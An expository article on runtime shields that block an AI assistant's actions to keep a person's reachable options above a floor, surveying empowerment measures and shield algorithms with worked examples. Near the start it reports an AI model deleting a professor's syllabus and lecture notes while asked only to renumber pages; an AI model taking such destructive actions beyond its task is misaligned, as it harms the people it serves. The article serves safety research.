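# Runtime shields that stop an AI assistant from reducing a person's options

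## A person's options and a filter on the assistant's actions

A runtime shield is a filter on an AI agent's actions. It checks each action the agent is about to take against a model of what could follow, and blocks or replaces any action that could lead to an outcome its designers have ruled out. Engineers have so far built shields mainly to stop robots, cars and drones from crashing. In principle, a shield could also stop an AI assistant from leaving a person with too few options while helping them.

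Ordinary work can cause such harm. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked the AI model Claude to renumber pages, and it deleted his entire current syllabus and a year of lecture notes on constitutional law. The files were later recovered from Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* (November 2026). Until then, Baude could not teach from the notes or revise them. Whether a deletion takes anything away from a person depends on what else exists, such as a backup, and a filter that checks only the delete command cannot detect that.

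Baude's case was a blunder, but an assistant can also close off options while working as designed. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) simulated a person on a small grid with blocks too heavy for the person to move, and a robot that could shift a block to any adjacent free cell. The robot saw the person and the blocks but not the cell the person wanted to reach. In one version, it guessed the goal from the person's movements, and a bad guess sometimes led it to put a block on top of the true goal. The person then stopped beside the block and waited, which gave the robot no new evidence, so neither moved until the trial timed out at 1,000 steps. When the person started in the middle of the grid with a block on every side, and the robot treated every cell as a possible goal, the person reached the goal in only half of the trials.

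### States, policies and what a person can still reach

That grid is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of an agent that acts step by step. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and, for each state and action, a probability for every possible next state. In the grid, each arrangement of person, robot and blocks is a state, and the robot's moves are the actions. Du and colleagues include the person's moves in the probabilities because the robot does not know how the person chooses. A policy is a rule that assigns each state an action, or a probability for each action.

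In reinforcement learning the agent does not know the probabilities at the start and finds a policy by trial and error. After each step $t$ it receives a reward $r_t$, a number, and it adjusts its policy to raise the expected value of the return

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Two things about this setup cause trouble for anyone who wants to protect a person. The agent often finds out that an action is bad by taking it. And because the return is a sum, good steps can make up for a terrible one.

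An option is something the person could still bring about from the current state, whether or not they want it. The crudest way to measure options is to count them. For their grid, Du and colleagues sampled 1,000 possible futures from a given state, counted the distinct final arrangements of person and blocks, and took the logarithm of that count. If only cells are counted, a person walled into a corner can reach just the one they are standing on, and the logarithm of one is zero. More refined measures also account for how reliably the person can reach a state and whether their own actions bring it about.

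Counting a person's options this way doesn't require guessing what the person wants. With the person boxed in at the centre, a robot that tried to increase the count got the person to the goal in every trial. It took 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.57 for a robot that guessed the goal from only two candidates, one of them correct.

In 2005 Klyubin and colleagues proposed empowerment, the greatest amount of information an agent's actions can carry about later states. For years researchers used it mostly to give artificial agents a motive of their own to act and explore. Du and colleagues used it to help someone else. They ran what was, to their knowledge, the first successful test of the idea with real users, who had to land a simulated spacecraft while sharing the controls with the assistant.

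### What a shield does

Shields come from hardware engineering. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) starts with the example of a traffic-light controller where a highway crosses a farm road. The sensors, pedestrian buttons and timing tricks may make the controller too complicated for anyone to prove it correct. The paper therefore adds a shield, a small component that enforces a few critical rules, such as never giving both roads a green light at once and giving both a red light when an emergency vehicle approaches. The shield changes the controller's output only when a rule would otherwise be broken, and then as little as possible. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) puts the same kind of shield around a learning agent, both during and after learning.

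A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from, while a post-shield replaces the agent's chosen action if it is not permitted. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) formally defines a pre-shield as a function from the history and current observation to a set of allowed actions. A post-shield also takes the agent's chosen action as an input.

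The check has to look ahead. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff. A shield that steps in at the edge is useless, so the shield must keep the car out of every state from which it can no longer stop. To identify those states, the shield needs an abstraction, a simplified model that keeps only what matters for the rule. Looking ahead matters at least as much for options. If an assistant lends out the only key to an office, nobody is locked out yet, but a lockout may already be unavoidable.

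### Three other ways to protect options

Designers could protect a person's options without any shield. The most popular proposal makes those options part of the assistant's goal. Du and colleagues write the reward as

$$R = R_{\text{original}} + c_{\text{emp}} \cdot \mathcal{E}_{\text{human}},$$

where $\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}$ is the person's estimated empowerment and the coefficient $c_{\text{emp}}$ sets how much it counts. There is a good argument for this. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) contains a proof that, under certain assumptions and over a long enough horizon, maximizing a close relative of empowerment puts a lower bound on the (squared) reward a person obtains on average across the goals they might have. But the formula also sets a price. With $c_{\text{emp}} = 1$ and empowerment in bits, consider a move that cuts the person from eight reachable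 outcomes to one. It costs three points in that step, and an assistant that looks no further will make the move whenever it earns more than three points elsewhere. The average in the proof hides something similar, since it can stay high while the one goal a particular person cares about drops out of reach.

Maximizing one person's options can also reduce another person's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, trained assistants to raise a user's empowerment in simulated grids that also contained a bystander. In 27 to 96% of the generated environments, depending on the conditions, the bystander had less empowerment than under a reference policy for the assistant, such as acting at random. Their everyday example is a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for the rest of the team to organize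 its own work.

A penalty discourages the assistant from destroying options as it pursues its task, but gives it no reward for creating new ones. Several published penalties for side effects work this way, though Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, point out that two of the best known measure what the agent's actions rule out from the agent's own perspective, rather than what a human can do. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, an essay arguing that AI systems should compute human agency separately from reward, instead describes a penalty for every goal the person loses. The designer may set this penalty high enough that no loss is acceptable.

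Even a high penalty does not amount to a shield for an agent that learns by trial and error, because the agent has to incur the penalty to learn about it. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments, a simulated car received a penalty for every crash into a wall. It never crashed with a shield, but without one it was still crashing when training ended. Raising the penalty can also lower performance. On one of their grids, an unshielded learner facing large penalties never reached the score that the other learners reached. If every available action carries some tiny chance of destroying an option, an infinite penalty makes all of them infinitely bad, and the assistant has no way to prefer the careful ones.

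Even a fully trained agent may find a penalty worth risking. The review *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) demonstrates this with a simulated delivery drone flying in wind. The drone lost reward for hitting a building, but without a shield it still learned to take the shortest and narrowest route, which carried a relatively high risk of collision. This behavior resulted from the rewards, not from a malfunction.

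The remaining alternative leaves the reward unchanged and limits the average loss of options over many runs. Suppose the limit is one bit per run. An assistant that takes nothing from nineteen people and twenty bits from the twentieth meets it exactly, although twenty bits is the difference between about a million reachable outcomes and one. A designer can do better by limiting the share of runs in which anyone's options fall below a set level, which is much closer to what a shield enforces. But this limit still applies to the policy as a whole. The learning algorithm estimates from many runs whether the policy complies, and nothing blocks a bad choice in a particular run before the assistant carries it out.

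A shield checks each action in the current state before the assistant takes it. If the rule it enforces could no longer hold afterwards, the shield blocks the action, however much reward it would have brought. Heitzig and Potham's assistant also evaluates actions in advance, using a model of the world to score each one by the human power likely to follow. But it only compares the scores, and no score rules an action out. Their formula gives every available action some probability, with better actions more likely, so the assistant could still take the worst one.

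The main drawback of a shield, as Alshiekh and colleagues acknowledge, is that someone has to supply an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when, before the agent starts. A shield is also only as strict as its rule. If the designers accept a small risk at each step, those risks can add up over a run. And a shield doesn't make an assistant helpful, since a useless assistant can pass every check. It therefore makes more sense to add a shield to a goal or a penalty than to use it in place of one. The goal gives the assistant a reason to clear the blocks away, and the shield stops it from dropping one where the person can never get past it.

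### Two literatures that have hardly met

Published shields mostly guard against collisions and similar physical mishaps. Alshiekh and colleagues tested theirs on robots that must not hit walls or a moving opponent, the car, a submarine game in which the player must surface before the oxygen runs out, and a water tank that must not overflow or run dry. The 2025 review demonstrates shields with drones avoiding buildings and each other, and lists computer games, robotics and autonomous driving as the main applications. For software assistants, the survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes runtime checks on permissions and budgets, and human approval before irreversible actions. An approval gate might well have caught the deletion of Baude's notes, but it would not have measured what Baude could still do afterwards.

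Researchers mostly use measures of a person's options as something to maximize. Du and colleagues do this, and *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* does too. Heitzig and Potham also maximize their measure, which is among the newest and uses the person's ability to attain a wide range of possible goals instead of information in bits.

Yang and colleagues come closest to combining a measure of a person's options with a filter on the assistant's actions. They define the loss from a single assistant action as the bystander's expected present and future empowerment under the reference policy, minus the bystander's expected empowerment if the assistant takes that action and then follows its own policy. A shield would need a measure roughly like this. Yang and colleagues use it to prove when an assistant will disempower a bystander overall, but they don't stop the assistant from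 taking the action. The essay on intent-aligned systems is more ambitious and calls for hard boundaries to protect human agency, but it offers no mechanism to enforce them.

A handful of searches of the preprint literature in December 2026 found no shield that enforces an option floor, meaning a lowest permitted value for the measure of what a person can still do, though one may exist. As far as the published record shows, combining a shield with an option floor means putting together parts that different researchers built for different purposes.

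A shield seems able to enforce a floor on a person's options. Alshiekh and colleagues' method accepts any safety rule, meaning any rule whose violation shows up after a finite number of steps. "The person's options never fall below the floor" is such a rule, provided the shield can work out from the current state how many options the person has. This is the difficult part. A sensor can record a collision, but whether a person has eight options left or one depends on things that have not happened and mostly never will, so the shield needs a model of what the person could do and what would result.

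## How a shield is computed

Most of the computation for a shield happens before the assistant takes its first action. An algorithm checks every state of a model to find those from which the assistant can keep following a given rule forever. The algorithm is the same whether the rule protects a water tank or a person's options, so this section starts with the tank, which is easier. In the later example with a person, the number of options is the number of rooms the person can reach.

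### From a rule to a game

Alshiekh and colleagues explain their construction using the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. While the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in every second. Up to 1 litre a second flows out, whether the valve is open or not. The controller that opens and closes the valve must never let the tank overflow or run dry. To limit wear, it must also keep the valve in each setting for at least three seconds.

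Someone first has to write these requirements in a form that a program can process. Alshiekh and colleagues use linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every step from now on" and $\mathbf{X}$ means "at the next step". One step is a second here, so the rule for opening the valve is

$$\mathbf{G}\big((\text{close} \wedge \mathbf{X}\,\text{open}) \rightarrow (\mathbf{XX}\,\text{open} \wedge \mathbf{XXX}\,\text{open})\big).$$

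This formula means that whenever the valve is closed now and open a second later, it stays open for two more seconds. Another formula applies the same rule to closing, and two more require the level to stay above 0 and below 100 litres.

A standard translation turns the formulas into an automaton, a set of states connected by arrows that tracks the rule while the system runs. The tank's automaton needs some memory, because how long ago the controller opened the valve affects whether it may close the valve now. Any breach of the rule leads to an error state. A rule about only the present moment, such as "the person can reach at least three rooms", needs no memory, so one ordinary state and the error state are enough.

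The abstraction describes how the water behaves, which the rule does not. For the tank, it is a second automaton that tracks the level and allows every change the flow rates permit. It leaves out energy use because that doesn't affect whether the tank overflows, even though saving energy is the controller's actual task and nobody knows in advance exactly how consumption depends on the level. The abstraction must include everything the real tank can do. It may also include things the tank would never do, but these make the shield more cautious.

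The two automata together form a game. Each state of the game pairs a state of the rule's automaton with a state of the abstraction. One player, the system, chooses the actions. The other player, the environment, determines everything else within the limits of the abstraction, which for an assistant includes what the person does. The system wins if play never reaches the error state. It also wins if the environment does something the abstraction excludes, so the shield's guarantee depends on how accurate the abstraction is. For a water tank, treating the environment as an opponent only means that the controller has to cope with the least favourable flow rates at every step.

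Alshiekh and colleagues merge all the error states into one, and all the states in which the abstraction has failed into another. The resulting game has 602 states, about what one would expect from roughly a hundred water levels and six valve conditions (open or closed, for one second, two seconds or at least three).

### Working backwards from the error state

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* calls a state unsafe if the rule is already broken there, and dangerous if the rule still holds but the environment can force a breach whatever the system does. Unsafe states are easy to list. A short algorithm finds the dangerous ones:

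1. Let $W$ be the set of all states in which the rule is not broken.
2. Remove from $W$ every state in which each available action could lead outside $W$.
3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing left to remove.

What remains is the winning region. If $T(s,a)$ stands for the set of states that could follow when the system takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $F$ for the states in which the rule is not broken, the same procedure reads

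$$W_0 = F, \qquad W_{i+1} = \{\, s \in W_i : T(s,a) \subseteq W_i \text{ for some action } a \,\}.$$

The procedure must end because a finite set can't keep shrinking. The result is a fixed point, meaning another round would change nothing.

*Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) avoids checking every state in every round by keeping a list of states that have just dropped out. For each state on the list, the program finds the actions that can lead to it and crosses them out. A state that loses its last action joins the list. Since the program crosses out each action in each state at most once, the work grows only in proportion to the size of the game.

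For the tank, the algorithm derives a limit that isn't written into the rule, which is that the controller may not open the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Once open, the valve must stay open for three seconds, during which up to 6 litres can flow in while nothing flows out. Opening it at 93 litres leads to 99 at worst, but opening it at 94 could lead to 100. Once closed, the valve must stay closed for three seconds, during which the tank can lose 3 litres, so when the water is low the shield opens the valve and keeps it open until the level reaches 4 litres.

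At 94 litres the tank hasn't overflowed, and it might not overflow even with the valve open, since someone might be running a bath. The shield blocks the valve anyway because the abstraction can't rule out an overflow. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that no shield using the same abstraction could block less and still guarantee the rule.

Computing this shield took less than a second on a desktop computer. The shields for the two robot grids took 2 seconds and 0.6 seconds, and the one for the simulated car took 2 seconds.

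### Reading off the permitted actions

With the winning region in hand, the rest is bookkeeping. A pre-shield gives the assistant every action that is certain to stay inside:

$$\text{permitted}(s) = \{\, a : T(s,a) \subseteq W \,\}.$$

A post-shield receives the assistant's choice $a$ and passes on

$$\text{shield}(s,a) = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } a \in \text{permitted}(s),\\ a' & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

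where $a'$ is some fixed member of $\text{permitted}(s)$. Inside the winning region this set is never empty, since a state without a permitted action would have dropped out in step 2. So the shield can't paint the assistant into a corner, provided the assistant starts inside. If it starts outside, no shield can guarantee the rule, and the designers have to relax it or change the starting point.

The toolkit in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides a pre-shield as a simple mask, which marks each action as allowed or not at every step. The assistant has to be able to use this mask. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that a post-shield, by contrast, works on an agent that has finished learning and has no information about the shield. This makes a post-shield the more natural choice for an assistant bought from someone else.

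Alshiekh and colleagues call these two designs "preemptive" and "post-posed". Some recent papers use "pre-shielding" for a shield that is active during training and "post-shielding" for one added at deployment. Despite the similar names, this is a different distinction, because either design can run during training or at deployment.

### A trolley at the top of a ramp

This invented example uses the algorithm unchanged. A person lives in a four-room flat where an assistant has to move a heavy trolley around. The person can't move the trolley, so its position determines how many rooms they can reach. The option floor is three rooms.

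| Trolley's position | Rooms in reach | Possible next positions | Meets the floor | In the winning region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: alcove | 4 | A, B, C | yes | yes |
| B: side passage, brake on | 3 | A, B | yes | yes |
| C: top of a ramp, brake off | 4 | D | yes | no |
| D: wedged in the hallway | 2 | D | no | no |

When the trolley is in the alcove, the assistant can leave it there, move it to the side passage or move it to the ramp. When the trolley is in the side passage, the assistant can leave it there or move it back to the alcove. When the trolley is on the ramp, it rolls into the hallway whatever the assistant does, and stays there.

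In temporal logic the rule is $\mathbf{G}(\text{rooms} \geq 3)$. Checking it requires no memory of earlier states, so the game has only the four states in the table. The algorithm starts with $W = \{A, B, C\}$, since D violates the rule. In the first round it removes C, because every action there leads to D. In the second round it checks A and B again and keeps both, because the trolley can remain in either place. The winning region is therefore $\{A, B\}$. When the trolley is in the alcove, the shield permits leaving it there or moving it to the side passage, but blocks the move to the ramp.

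A filter that checked only the next state would allow that move, because with the trolley at the top of the ramp, the person can reach all four rooms, one more than the floor requires. A filter that ranked moves by the number of rooms would even rank the ramp above the side passage, where the person temporarily loses a room. Checking the floor after each action is therefore not enough, however accurately the filter counts the rooms.

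Suppose the trolley's brake might slip in the side passage, so that a trolley left there could end up in the hallway. Then $T(B, \text{stay})$ contains D, and the shield no longer permits leaving the trolley in B. But B remains in the winning region because the assistant can still take the trolley back to the alcove. The assistant may therefore park the trolley in B for one step, but must then return it. The probability of a slip makes no difference in this kind of game, so a shield that accepts a small risk needs a model with probabilities.

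The result depends just as much on the floor. With a floor of four rooms, only A is left in the winning region, so the shield never lets the trolley leave the alcove. With a floor of two, every position is acceptable, including the hallway, so the shield would let the trolley roll.

When a post-shield blocks an action, it must also choose a replacement. If the assistant tries to push the trolley to the ramp, the shield can leave it in the alcove or move it to the side passage, and both keep the rule. Alshiekh and colleagues' construction allows an arbitrary choice, so a correctly built shield might move the trolley to the side passage and take a room away from the person. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a safe replacement can also be a poor way for the agent to do its task. As one remedy, Alshiekh and colleagues suggest having the agent submit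 a ranked list of actions, from which the shield takes the first permitted one. A shield meant to protect a person's options could instead pick the permitted action that leaves the most open, which here means leaving the trolley in the alcove.

The trolley also shows how much the definition of a state matters. Cano and colleagues give the example of a car one metre from a wall, which is safe if parked and lethal at high speed. In a model that recorded only the car's position, these would be the same state. A model of the flat that left out the brake would have the same problem.

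Cano and colleagues are mainly interested in rules about change, such as limits on speed or acceleration. A rule about options might forbid losing more than one room in a single step. To enforce such a rule, a shield has to store the previous state. A limit on acceleration requires two past states, and so on, and Cano and colleagues prove that in general fewer are not enough. With $|S|$ states, $|A|$ actions and $k$ stored states, the worst-case computing time grows as $|S|^{k+1} \cdot |A|$, so each additional stored state multiplies it by $|S|$.

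The program can avoid much of the computation by solving the simpler rules first. A car that is already bound to break the speed limit needs no check for harsh braking. In a test on a grid of roughly 470 by 120 cells, with limits up to the fourth order, this approach cut the computing time from 48 seconds to 19 because the program could discard almost 90% of the candidate histories before each later stage. When the simpler rules eliminated few histories, the approach saved little time or even made the computation slower.

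### Looking ahead while the system runs

A shield computed in advance covers every state, including those the assistant will never visit. This hardly matters in a flat with one trolley, but each additional object multiplies the number of states. Ten objects with four positions each give about a million combinations. The 2025 review reports that current methods can handle models with billions of states, but that real applications may need far more.

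Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020), in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, proposed computing the shield during the run instead, and only for the states that might come up next. They tested it on a two-player version of the game Snake, in which each player steers a growing snake through corridors and can turn only at crossings. While the snake travels down a corridor, the shield builds a small model of everything that could happen up to and beyond the next crossing, including the opponent's possible moves. For each exit from the crossing, it calculates the lowest achievable probability of a collision within a set number of steps, called the horizon. When the snake arrives, the shield blocks the exits that are too risky.

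*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022), the extended version of this work, reports how long this takes. Up to a horizon of 17 steps, every computation finished within a second. At 20 steps, the slowest took about three seconds. The time grows exponentially with the horizon, and close to 30 steps the average exceeded ten seconds and the slowest computations took minutes. Computing a shield in advance for a similar game, with a horizon of ten steps, had taken about six hours on an ordinary laptop. But a shield computed in advance only has to look up its answer when the agent runs, while the online shield has no guaranteed time limit. Könighofer and colleagues therefore recommend theirs only where the agent can wait for the result.

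A shield with a limited horizon can allow an action that makes a bad outcome unavoidable. Suppose the ramp in the flat is so long that the trolley takes ten steps to roll down it. If the assistant pushes the trolley to the top now, the trolley reaches the top after one step and the hallway after eleven. A shield with a horizon of ten detects no problem and allows the push. One step later, the hallway is within the horizon, but no action can keep the trolley from reaching it. The backward algorithm needs a few more rounds for a longer ramp, but it always works back to the top.

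Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may reach a state where every action is very risky. Their shield then still permits the least risky action so that the system can keep running, but by that point the protection has failed. They advise a horizon longer than the distance between two decisions. This works well for an agent moving through corridors between decisions, but it wouldn't help an assistant that keeps making unrelated decisions, such as how to do the laundry, while a danger develops.

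*Towards Responsible AI* describes a related failure in shields that enforce fairness over fixed periods and start afresh each time. A run can satisfy the requirement at the end of one period but leave a history from which no shield can guarantee that the next period will satisfy it. The shield can allow such a history because it looks ahead only to the end of the current period.

Könighofer and colleagues discuss an alternative to longer horizons called model predictive shielding, which uses a backup policy and a set of states known to be permanently safe. The shield allows an action only if the backup policy could then bring the system into that set within the horizon. In the flat, the set could consist of the alcove and the side passage with a reliable brake. No policy can return the trolley there once it is on the ramp, so the shield blocks the push however long the ramp is. It also blocks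 harmless actions after which returning to the set would take longer than the horizon.

This looks like the better trade-off for protecting options. Collisions tend to follow soon after the mistake that caused them, and a horizon of 15 steps was enough for the snake to avoid them throughout training, but options can take much longer to disappear. If a recycle bin empties itself after thirty days, any shield that checks only a week ahead will classify deleting a file as harmless.

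### When the rule changes

All these shields enforce a rule fixed in advance, but a person's needs change. Someone who normally gets by with three rooms may need all four when a guest comes to stay. Computing a new shield takes time, and until it is ready the assistant has either the wrong shield or none. Preparing a shield for every possible combination of rules would avoid this delay, but could require $2^n$ shields for $n$ separate rules.

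Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, compute one shield per rule in advance and combine the ones they need at run time. They first keep only the actions that all the relevant shields permit, but this can leave the system stuck. For example, the trolley might reach a landing from which it must roll into either the bedroom doorway or the kitchen doorway, blocking it. The shield that keeps the bedroom accessible permits the landing because the trolley can still go to the kitchen doorway, and the kitchen's shield permits it because the trolley can still go to the bedroom doorway. With both shields in force, the trolley has no permitted action on the landing. Corsi and colleagues therefore run the backward algorithm again on what is left, which removes the landing and any action that could lead there. Two people sharing a flat,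 each with an option floor, could easily produce such a conflict.

The second run takes little computation because the individual shields have already eliminated most of the bad actions. Corsi and colleagues tried the method on a simulated robot that could see only nearby obstacles, so its rule changed as it moved. Even the coarsest grid they used divided the robot's field of view into 400 cells, each with its own shield. Preparation took about 3 to 19 minutes, depending on how fine the grid was. Each update during the run took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds, and was up to five times faster than computing a new shield from scratch.

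However fast the shield is recomputed, a new rule may already be broken when it takes effect. Suppose the trolley is in the side passage when the guest arrives and the required minimum rises from three rooms to four. The new winning region contains only the alcove, so the rule is broken before the assistant can act. The assistant can fix this by moving the trolley back to the alcove, but it couldn't if the trolley were in the hallway.

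Corsi and colleagues avoid the problem for their robot by treating everything beyond its field of view as an obstacle. Each shield keeps the robot safe within the area it can see and stays in force until the robot reaches a state from which the next shield can take over. This works as long as the obstacles stand still, but it is very cautious, and the robot sometimes got stuck in the simulations. An assistant that assumed every option it couldn't see was unavailable might also get little done.

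*Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a shield with an explicit list of assumptions about the environment. If the environment violates one of them during the run, a program repairs the specification and computes a new shield from it.

A shield can also require that something good happens. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) presents post-shields that enforce rules of the form "this must happen again and again", such as a robot's visits to a charging station. These shields can take on new rules during a run, provided the run is then inside the combined winning region. In the flat, a minimum of three reachable rooms allows the assistant to leave the trolley in the side passage forever, but a rule that all four rooms must become reachable again and again would force it to bring the trolley back.

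The method suits assistants that choose their actions with certain probabilities. The shield sets the probability of any forbidden action to zero. It raises the probability of a required action each time the assistant passes up a chance to take it. A setting $\gamma$, which the operator can change during the run, determines by how much. If the assistant in the side passage would return the trolley with probability 0.1, then after passing up $n$ chances in a row the shield makes this

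$$\frac{0.1 + \gamma n}{1 + \gamma n}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.2$, the probability reaches 0.55 after five missed chances. A cut-off removes any action whose probability becomes too small. If the cut-off is 0.1, the assistant can no longer leave the trolley in place after forty missed chances and has to return it. A lower $\gamma$ interferes less with the assistant's plans, but the person waits longer for the fourth room.

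## Measuring how many options a person has

Counting rooms was enough for the flat with the trolley, because the person knew every room and could reliably walk into any open one. Real options can be unreliable, like a bus that might not come, or unknown to the person, like a benefit they could claim but have never heard of. They also differ in value, so a hundred new ringtones don't make up for a lost phone. The published measures treat such cases differently, so a shield could allow an action under one measure and block it under another.

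### Counting what a person can reach

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, trained simulated helpers to give another agent, the leader, more choice without knowing its goals. Their simplest measure, discrete choice, is the number of states the leader could be in after $n$ steps:

$$DC^n(s) = \big|\{\, s' : P(S_{t+n} = s' \mid S_t = s) > 0 \,\}\big|.$$

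The probabilities come from the leader's own policy, so a place counts in full even if the leader reaches it only once in a million tries, but it doesn't count if the leader could go there and never would.

A second measure, entropic choice, takes the probabilities into account:

$$EC^n(s) = -\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\,\log_2 P(s' \mid s).$$

This is the entropy of the leader's later state, in bits. It is highest when all reachable states are equally likely, and it never exceeds the logarithm of the number of reachable states. A third measure, immediate choice, looks only one step ahead and assumes that every action leads to a different state, so it equals the entropy of the leader's next action. Although this measure is crude, three helpers trained to raise it in a simulated game of tag protected the leader from pursuers better than helpers trained on the leader's own reward.

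Welfare economists also arrived at counting options, but they derived it from axioms. *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (Pattanaik and Xu, 1990, online 2016) proves that the only way to rank sets of options by freedom of choice that satisfies three plausible axioms is to count the options in each set. Pattanaik and Xu call this rule naive, so their proof gives as much reason to question the axioms as to count options.

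Counting a person's options also requires deciding which outcomes are different. Du and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that controls four doors. One leads to a space too small for the person, and two lead to the same place, so opening all four gives the person no more options than opening the right two. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, compare turning a page with the left hand and with the right. The outcomes differ if the measure includes what the reader feels and sees while turning it, but not if only the visible page matters.

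### Empowerment

Klyubin and colleagues took their measure from the theory of communication. They treat a person's actions $A$ as a message that the person sends into the world, and the later state $S'$ as the message that arrives. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel:

$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S'), \qquad I(A;S') = H(S') - H(S' \mid A).$$

$H(S')$ is the entropy of the later state, and $H(S' \mid A)$ is the part that remains once the actions are known. Subtracting it removes the randomness that the person doesn't control. The maximum is taken over every possible way of choosing actions, so the result depends on the person's situation, not their habits. If nothing is random, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes.

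In the original definition, $S'$ is what the agent's sensors register. If a patient can make a particular neuron fire but never perceives any effect, this adds nothing to the patient's empowerment, even if a neurosurgeon can see the neuron firing. Du and colleagues instead use the state of the world as $S'$, which suits a shield better because people can lose things without noticing.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* drops the maximum and uses the person's actual behaviour. The result is effective empowerment,

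$$\mathcal{E} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, I(a_t; s^+ \mid s_t)\Big],$$

where $a_t$ is the person's action at step $t$ and $s^+$ is a state at some random later time. This is easier to estimate because it needs only samples of what people do. But it makes a poor basis for a shield. Someone who takes the same road to work every day, without exception, has an effective empowerment of zero on that trip, however many other roads are open. An assistant could close all the others and the score would not move.

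### Goal-based power

Heitzig and Potham object that a number of bits says nothing about whether people can get what they might want. They start from a list of possible goals. A goal $g$ is a set of states, such as all those in which the person is at home, and the person's capability for it is

$$C(s,g) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \in g,\\ 0 & \text{if the run has ended outside } g,\\ \gamma_h\, \mathbb{E}\,[\,C(s',g)\,] & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

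This is the probability that the person would attain the goal if they pursued it, reduced by a factor $\gamma_h$ below 1 for each step it takes. The expectation over the next state $s'$ depends on the assistant's policy and on a human behaviour model, which specifies what the person does when pursuing $g$. Individual power combines the capabilities for all goals:

$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C(s,g)^{\zeta}.$$

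With $k$ goals that the person can attain for certain and at once, this is $\log_2 k$, the logarithm of a count again.

The form of both equations follows largely from axioms. Capability must depend only on the probabilities of what happens. It must be zero exactly when the goal is out of reach, one when the person has attained it, and less than one otherwise. Before the goal is attained, capability may depend only on the distribution of capabilities in the next state, and it must rise continuously with them. Whatever two situations have in common must not affect which is better. Together, these conditions imply that capability is an expected value, with some increasing function applied before and after averaging. Heitzig and Potham choose the simplest such function, multiplication by $\gamma_h$, which they acknowledge is a pragmatic choice.

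The axioms for individual power do more of the work:

| Requirement | What it forces |
|---|---|
| Labels of goals don't matter, more capability is always better, goals with equal capability in two states don't affect their ranking, and unreachable goals add nothing | A sum over goals of some increasing function of capability |
| Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises power | The function curves upwards |
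| Delaying all goals equally doesn't change any ranking | The function is a power, $C^\zeta$, with $\zeta > 1$ |
| Power in two unrelated situations adds up | A logarithm around the sum |

Heitzig and Potham suggest setting the reliability parameter $\zeta$ to 2, for reasons of symmetry. Power is $\log_2 k$ if the person alone decides which of $k$ outcomes occurs, and $(1-\zeta)\log_2 k$ if chance alone decides, with equal odds. With $\zeta = 2$, the second value is the negative of the first. This argument isn't based on evidence about how much people mind uncertainty.

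### Two buttons under each measure

Suppose a person has two buttons and two possible outcomes, and each button produces its intended outcome with probability 0.9. The count is 2. Channel capacity is highest when the person presses both buttons equally often. The later state then has an entropy of 1 bit, of which 0.47 bits are noise, so empowerment is 0.53 bits. For goal-based power with $\zeta = 2$, each outcome contributes $0.9^2 = 0.81$, and $\log_2(0.81 + 0.81)$ is 0.70 bits. (This leaves out discounting and the goal of staying put.)

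The buttons vary across the table. The two measures that depend on actual behaviour are calculated for a person who presses the first button nine times out of ten.

| Measure | Always works | Works 90% of the time | Outcome is a coin toss | Wires crossed, person unaware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Entropic choice (bits) | 0.47 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Empowerment (bits) | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
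| Effective empowerment (bits) | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Goal-based power (bits) | 1.00 | 0.70 | −1.00 | −5.64 |

The count ignores how reliable the buttons are. Entropic choice is worse because it treats noise as choice, so it rises as the buttons deteriorate and is highest when they do nothing. Franzmeyer and colleagues point out that entropic choice equals empowerment only if the world is deterministic and the person's own policy replaces the maximum in the definition of empowerment.

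In the last column, each button produces the other button's outcome with probability 0.9. The actions still carry as much information as before, so empowerment doesn't change, but a person who wants the first outcome now gets it one time in ten. If the person discovers the swap and switches buttons, goal-based power returns to 0.70 bits. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves more generally that rewiring which goal leads to which outcome can reduce every capability to zero without changing how much an observer learns about the person's goal.

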